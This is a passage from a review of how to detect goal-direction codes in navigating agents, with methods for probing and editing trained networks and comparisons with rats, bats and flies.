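where $G$ is a bell-shaped curve, $\theta$ is the direction under consideration and $\theta_c$ is the direction the cell prefers. At each step, the agent adds up the activity of the cells for each of eight compass directions and usually takes the direction with the highest total. This is close to the way a rat could use the fantail.

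Before any learning, the designers set each cell's preferred direction roughly towards the first goal, with some random noise. During learning, when the agent received a reward, the cells whose fields it had crossed shifted their preferred directions towards the direction it had travelled there. A penalty shifted them away from that direction, and in both cases the most recently active cells shifted most.

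In a standard test maze, a sink model with 100 cells reached the goal in 80 per cent of its first ten attempts, compared with 22 and 2 per cent for two general-purpose learning methods. The sink model had an advantage because its cells already pointed at the goal, while the other methods started without that information. In a fairer test, Espino and Krichmar moved the goal. The sink model at first did much worse than before because its cells still pointed to the old location, but within 20 attempts it had overtaken the others again.

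The average sink also moved towards the new goal, as in the rats, but this is less informative because of how the researchers calculated sinks. A model cell prefers the same compass direction everywhere in its field, and that direction defines a line, not a point. To get a point, the researchers multiplied the preferred direction by the cell's distance from the goal, so a cell that points straight at the goal has its sink at the goal by definition.

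Moving the goal can shift a cell's calculated sink before any learning occurs. Suppose a cell at (8, 5) points west. With the goal at (5, 5), the cell's distance from the goal is 3 and its sink is at (5, 5). If the goal moves to (2, 3) and the calculation uses the new distance, 6.3, the sink jumps to (1.7, 5), which is closer to the new goal although the cell still points west. The gradual part of the shift must come from learning, but the plotted positions are not comparable with those in rats, where researchers searched for sinks without using the goal's location.

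In mazes with obstacles, the cells' preferred directions came to curve around the blocks, so an agent following them would not get stuck, whereas a rat using the fantail could get stuck behind a long wall. Espino and Krichmar predict that in such mazes, real cells with sinks may point to subgoals, such as the end of a wall, instead of the goal. In Yu and colleagues' model, the sinks would stay around the goal unless the input that carries the goal's direction changed. Recording from rats in a maze with one long wall could help distinguish the two accounts.

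Dukenbaev, Gerstenslager and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation*, gave their simulated robot a different kind of goal signal. Its place cells develop fields as it explores, in three layers with small, medium and large fields. The designers assigned one reward cell to each goal in every layer. When the robot first reaches a goal, the model replays its path in reverse and strengthens the connections from the place cells along the path to that goal's reward cell, with smaller increases for places farther back. The reward cell's activity then rises as the robot approaches the goal.

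A reward cell of this kind signals something like distance and, like the reward-relative cells in Sosa and colleagues' mice, gives no direction. The robot gets the direction by using connections between place cells, which it learned while exploring, to estimate how active the reward cell would be if it moved in each of eight directions. It can therefore simulate the trial steps that a rat with only a distance signal would have to take physically.

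### Activity or connections

The agents differ most in where they keep the goal, which also determines how quickly they can change it.

| Agent | What the designers supplied | What training or experience produced | What a new goal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banino and colleagues | Stored grid code of the goal | Allocentric goal vector in the policy network | One visit |
| Vijayabaskaran and Cheng, guidance | Reward only | Place-like units, mildly clustered at the goal | Not tested |
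| Vijayabaskaran and Cheng, aiming | Reward and a visible cue | Egocentric vector units for the cue | A look at the cue |
| Lin and colleagues | Reward and fixed sequences | Place fields that shift with the reward | About 50 million frames |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Position as a training target | Allocentric code of past and future positions | Finding a patch during the episode |
| Espino and Krichmar | Cells that point at the first goal | Directions that bend round obstacles | Fewer than 20 attempts |
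| Dukenbaev and colleagues | A reward cell for each goal | A map of closeness to the goal | One visit and a replay |

Recording only the activity of Lin and colleagues' agent would reveal place fields but could easily reveal no goal signal, although the agent reliably reaches its goal. The same could be true of some animals. LaChance and colleagues' rats returned for weeks to one unmarked zone, but recordings from their entorhinal and postrhinal cortex contained no sign of it. A goal that never moves can be stored in the strength of connections, which neither electrodes nor a decoder would detect. Goals that change from trial to trial, as on the bats' and rats' mazes with movable goals, are harder to store this way, so tasks that use them are better for finding goal-direction neurons and their artificial counterparts.

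## How to test a trained network for a goal code

An experimenter can record every unit of a trained network, rerun the same episode with only the goal changed, and overwrite any activity along the way, which nobody can do with a rat. The tests that biologists devised for bats, rats and flies therefore also work on networks, and most are more precise there. They have the same pitfalls, though, and the probe, the tool network researchers use most, adds another.

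A probe is a simple decoder trained to read a variable, such as the direction of the goal, from a network's activity. A linear probe multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant.

### Episodes that separate heading from goal direction

A capable agent faces its goal most of the time, so a probe for goal direction can succeed on a network that contains only a compass. Suppose that a network's units encode heading and nothing about the goal. If the training episodes all show the agent running straight at its goal, the probe learns to output the heading. With the goal at (4, 5), this happens:

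| Moment | Heading | True allocentric goal direction | Probe's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At (1, 1), running at the goal | 53.1° | 53.1° | 53.1° | 0° |
| At (4, 1), running at the goal | 90° | 90° | 90° | 0° |
| At (1, 1), walking east round a wall | 0° | 53.1° | 0° | 53.1° |
| At (1, 1), walking directly away | 233.1° | 53.1° | 233.1° | 180° |

A probe that reads only the agent's heading can seem to decode goal direction when its error is averaged over ordinary episodes. If the agent's heading is about 5 degrees off the goal direction on 90 per cent of steps and random on the rest, the probe's average error is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 90 = 13.5 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. Scoring only the steps where the agent was not heading for its goal shows that the probe does no better than guessing on them.

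The test episodes therefore need many such steps. On the honeycomb maze, the rats produced them by looking around in all directions while they waited between choices. With an agent, the experimenter can produce them by blocking its way, or by overriding its actions so that it turns a full circle at many places.

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng placed their agent directly at each point of a 25 by 25 grid, facing each of six directions, rather than running episodes. They recorded all 50 units in the layer before the output. The 3,750 views cover every combination of place and heading equally, so no data have to be discarded, unlike in the occupancy matching that LaChance and colleagues used for rats. The method works because the network had no memory, so its activity depended only on the current image. A recurrent agent's activity also depends on how it reached a place, so the experimenter has to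 steer it there. Steering can put the agent in situations it rarely met in training, and a code that disappears in those situations may still be present in normal behaviour.

### A search that does not assume the goal

To classify units in the task with a visible cylinder, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng kept the agent in the centre of the room and moved the cylinder over the grid. This method finds units tuned to the cylinder but would miss a unit tuned to a corner or to the room's centre. Searching for convergence sinks avoids this problem because it does not require the goal to be the reference point.

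The problem of multiple comparisons is larger in networks. Testing a layer of 512 units against the 986 candidate points that Ormond and O'Keefe used takes 504,832 tests, and about 25,000 of them would pass at the 5 per cent level even if no unit were tuned. Comparing each unit's best point with the best points from shuffled data corrects for the number of points, but about 26 of the 512 units would still pass by chance, so the number that pass has to be well above that.

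The shuffle can be better in a trained network than in animals. Ormond and O'Keefe needed two tests, because one broke up the cells' bursts and the other did not repeat the search. With an agent, the experimenter can pair a unit's activity in one episode with the agent's movements in another that had a different start and goal, and then repeat the whole search. This removes only the link between activity and movement and keeps the natural smoothness of both records.

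An untrained copy of the network, with random connections, provides a control that is not available in animal experiments. Even untrained image-recognition networks contain units that meet the usual criteria for place cells and head-direction cells, presumably because views from neighbouring places look alike. If training produced the goal code, the untrained copy should lack it.

The search should also cover combinations of units, because a search of single units would miss a code like the one in the fly's PFL3 cells. Searching the principal components of a layer's activity as well as its units would reduce this risk.

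### Why the frame matters to a linear probe

Let the goal lie $dx$ units east and $dy$ units north of an agent with heading $\varphi$. Its egocentric coordinates are

$$\text{forward} = dx\cos\varphi + dy\sin\varphi, \qquad \text{left} = dy\cos\varphi - dx\sin\varphi$$

If the goal is 3 units east and 4 north and the agent faces north, the goal is 4 units ahead and 3 to the right (left = −3). If the agent turns to face east, the goal is 3 units ahead and 4 to the left.

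Every term is a product of an offset and a function of the heading. A linear probe can add its inputs but can't multiply them. Suppose a network has separate units for $dx$, $dy$, $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$, which together carry all the information needed. The table gives four cases in which the goal is straight ahead or straight behind.

| Goal | Agent faces | $dx$ | $\cos\varphi$ | Forward |
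|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units east | East | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 units east | West | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 units west | East | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 units west | West | −3 | −1 | 3 |

The top and bottom rows together contain each value of $dx$ and each value of $\cos\varphi$ once, and so do the two middle rows. Any weighted sum must therefore give both pairs the same total, but the correct totals are 6 and −6. The best a linear probe can do is output 0 every time, which is no better than guessing. A linear probe for allocentric direction can fail in the same way on a network that holds an egocentric goal vector and a compass, because $dx = \text{forward}\cos\varphi - \text{left}\sin\varphi$.

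A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can do the multiplication itself, so its success doesn't show that the agent's network does it. Training a separate linear probe for each heading is more informative. At a fixed heading, the sine and cosine are constants, so both frames are linearly readable. The experimenter then tests each probe at the other headings. If the code is allocentric, a probe for "forward" trained while the agent faces north learns to read $dy$. With the goal 3 east and 4 north, it outputs 4 at every heading, but the right answer is 3 when the agent faces east and −4 when it faces south. If the code is egocentric, the same probe works at every heading.

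Simmons-Edler and colleagues could linearly decode their foraging agent's position in allocentric but not egocentric coordinates. An agent that kept allocentric displacement and heading in separate units would give the same result, even if it combined them whenever it chose a move.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, move through mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, given as text with one symbol per square. They trained probes to predict each square's contents from the model's activity. On 11 by 11 mazes, a small neural network probe was right for 75.7 per cent of squares and a linear probe for 39.1 per cent. The researchers concluded that the model encodes the maze non-linearly.

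The linear probe's failure doesn't show that the goal code is nonlinear, because each probe received the model's activity together with the coordinates of the square in question. Suppose the goal is at (2, 2) in maze A and at (9, 9) in maze B. The probe should give a high goal score to A's activity with (2, 2) and to B's activity with (9, 9), and a low score to the swapped pairs. A linear probe adds one score for the activity to another for the coordinates, so the two matching pairs must have the same total score as the two swapped pairs. It would fail even if one unit encoded the goal's column and another its row. A linear probe that outputs the goal's row and column would be a fair test. The probes for distance to the goal fit this explanation. They received no coordinates, and before the model began to reason, the linear probe explained 42 per cent of the variance in path distance and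 the neural network 40 per cent.

### Hiding, moving and removing the goal

The four manipulations that separate object codes from goal codes in animals are easy to carry out with an agent. If the agent receives its goal as an input, the experimenter can switch the goal by changing only that input. If the agent has to discover the goal, the experimenter moves the reward between episodes and checks whether the units' reference points move with it. This test needs an agent whose goal also moved during training, because a network can store a fixed goal in its connection weights.

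Arghal and colleagues' mazes with keys show why the object test matters. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model collected it and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up on 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards it. In mazes with two equally short routes, the model took the one with the key 67 per cent of the time.

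A probe that finds the key in the model's activity could be detecting it as an object, a distraction or a goal, and the model's movements alone would not show which. An experimenter could leave the maze unchanged and rewrite the instructions so that the key is the destination. An object code would stay the same, while a goal code would switch from representing the old goal to representing the key.

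Hiding the goal is harder with this model. When it could see only nearby squares, it retraced its path and walked into walls and known dead ends, so the researchers used mazes it could see in full. The text input for those mazes gives the goal's location at every step, so a probe that decodes the location may be detecting a copy of the input rather than a memory.

### Comparing correct and failed episodes

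On the honeycomb maze, the directional signal of the cells with convergence sinks had rotated away from the goal before the rats made mistakes. The equivalent test for a network is to find the best move toward the decoded goal, then check whether the agent's wrong moves match it.

Arghal and colleagues decoded the positions of the agent and the goal at each step and computed the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. They took this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

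The figure should be compared with chance. On an open floor, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so about half of all moves would look right even on a map that placed the agent and the goal at random. In mazes without loops, usually only one move is right, so chance is nearer a quarter. The figure there was 37 per cent.

The decoded map also predicted the model's moves less well than the real maze did. Averaged over the five sizes, 82.5 per cent of moves were right on the decoded map and 86.9 per cent in the real maze. If the model had been acting on the map the probe recovered, errors included, the decoded map should have predicted its moves better, so the probe probably recovers a blurred copy of what the model uses. When the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the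 real maze, but every extra candidate also makes more moves count as right.

### Editing the code

A probe detects a correlation, so the experimenter also has to change the code and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban. (Thomas Bush led this study, and a different Bush led the 2015 theory of navigation with grid cells.) In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

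The agent had no built-in model of the game and learned by reinforcement over 250 million steps. Its network has three recurrent layers, and each layer's memory has the same 8 by 8 layout as the game, with 32 units for each square. The network runs three rounds of computation before every move.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Most squares get that answer, so a probe that always outputs "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which calculates an F1 score for each of the five answers separately and averages the five scores. If 90 per cent of squares were "never", a probe that always output "never" would be 90 per cent accurate but would score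 only 0.19 out of 1.

The researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board to see what a probe could decode without the network. The probes on the network's memory did far better. Giving them the 3 by 3 patch around a square instead of the square alone hardly helped, so the plan for each square is stored at the matching position in the memory. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plan came closer to what the agent eventually did.

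For the edits, they designed 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Rotating and mirroring these gave 200 levels of each kind. Left alone, the agent took the short way. The edit adds the probe's own weights for an answer, $w_k$, to the 32 units $g_{x,y}$ of a square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

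The researchers added the "never" weights on squares of the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by taking the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
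|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors are an important control because they made the agent take the long route about 30 per cent of the time. Apparently, any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The random vectors' success rate had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across the five sets for the agent's path. The probe weights worked far more often and more consistently, which is good evidence that the agent uses this code to choose its moves.

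The code is closer to a route than to a goal vector. The arrow on each square gives the next step from that square in an allocentric direction, such as "up", and the arrows join into a path from a box to a target. The probes' labels also come from what the agent did later, so the probes cannot distinguish a code for the coming path from a code for the destination.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) comes closer to a goal code, with probes for the next box and the next target. Its later version criticizes Bush and colleagues for using simple levels that mostly don't require long-term planning. That is true of the hand-made levels they used for their edits, but their probe scores come from 1,000 episodes on a standard set of levels.

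### How the agent should behave after an edit

An edit can also reveal the reference frame. Suppose the experimenter holds a candidate code at one value for a whole episode. Different codes predict different paths:

| Code held constant | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| Allocentric goal direction, at north | Walks north from any starting place and heading |
| Egocentric goal direction, at 90° to the left | Keeps turning left and never settles on a heading |
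| The goal's place | Walks to that place from anywhere and stays near it |

Banino and colleagues' agent behaved as in the last row when they swapped its stored goal code.

Editing a goal direction takes care because directions lie on a circle. Suppose two units hold the cosine and sine of the allocentric goal direction, so that east is (1, 0), north is (0, 1) and west is (−1, 0). Adding the vector for north to the activity for east gives (1, 1), which points north-east but is 1.41 times as long as any activity the network normally produces. Moving in a straight line from east to west passes through (0, 0), which has no direction. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line edits with edits that follow the curved surface on which a network's activity normally lies. For a goal direction, following that surface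 means rotating the vector around the circle, through north or south, without changing its length.

Even if an edit fails, the network may still use the goal code. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the effects of such edits depend heavily on the layer, the strength of the edit and the network's architecture, and that an edit can accidentally activate a correlated feature.

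Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7 by 7 mazes that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was right in both. They then copied the model's activity from one maze into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, although they could decode the goal's position from single layers with probes. Copying all the layers at once did change the move, but only when the copied activity came from the maze's symbols or the position just before the answer.

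The success with all layers reveals little about where the code is. The rest of the model gets its information about the maze from the activity at the maze's symbols, so replacing all of that activity is nearly the same as giving the model the other maze. Replacing all the activity just before the answer nearly replaces the answer. The failures are more informative because they suggest the model can still get the original position from the layers the researchers didn't change. Copying every combination of neighbouring layers would show how many layers must be copied to change the move.

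### When a readable code makes no difference

Even a perfect goal code can be of little use to an agent. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used recorded data to train simulated robots to reach any goal in a maze. Each network received its goal as a list of up to 256 numbers, each giving the path distance from a landmark in the maze to the goal. Earlier methods learn to estimate these distances, but Sakib and colleagues calculated them exactly.

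The code $\varphi(g)$ of goal $g$ makes it easy to recover the path distance from any position $s$:

$$\hat d(s,g) = \min_i\big[d(a_i,s) + \varphi_i(g)\big]$$

where $d(a_i,s)$ is the distance between landmark $a_i$ and the agent. If one landmark is 3 steps from the agent and 5 from the goal, and another is 2 from the agent and 4 from the goal, the estimate is 6. Because the formula has nothing to train, it measures only what the code contains. A trained probe could memorise the distances that belong to each goal.

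In a large maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 30.0 per cent of attempts with the exact code and 32.2 per cent with a learned one. When the researchers gave each square of the maze a list of random numbers as its code, which identified the goal but contained no distances, the robot succeeded in 31.9 per cent of attempts. When they attached the same kind of random code to the robot's own position instead, success rose by about 40 percentage points. The robot seems to have been limited by how well the network could tell where the robot was.

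In nine comparisons across mazes, robots and learning methods, the exact code was clearly better than the learned one twice, by 6.4 and 19.5 points, and clearly worse once, by 8.2. Each task has one fixed maze, so a network can learn the way to each labelled square without needing the distances. Random labels would be useless in a maze the network had never seen.

Sakib and colleagues also trained a new network for every code, so their experiment shows that an agent can learn to do without distances. It doesn't show whether an agent trained on the exact code ignores them. Testing that would require training an agent with the exact code and then scrambling only the distances, while keeping each goal's code distinct. If the agent still reached its goals, the distances would be readable but unused.

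### What a network can tell us about an animal

A positive result in a network does not transfer directly to a brain. The Sokoban agent's designers gave its memory the same layout as the game board, so it is unsurprising that the plan for each square is stored at the matching position. The language model gets the whole maze at once and has no body to turn. Neither system had to remember a goal it could not see, which is when the hippocampus seems to matter most. Training also differs, since 250 million steps is far more practice than a rat gets.

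Biologists can still use networks to check their methods. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the tools of neuroscience are of limited use for understanding brains if they can't explain an agent whose every unit and movement is on record. Yu and colleagues' model has already provided one such check by producing convergence sinks from place cells without directional tuning. An experimenter could run the same search for sinks on three networks: one that receives a goal vector, one that stores only routes, and one whose goal never moves and is held in its connections. If all three had sinks near the goal, finding sinks in a rat would not show which network the rat's brain resembles.
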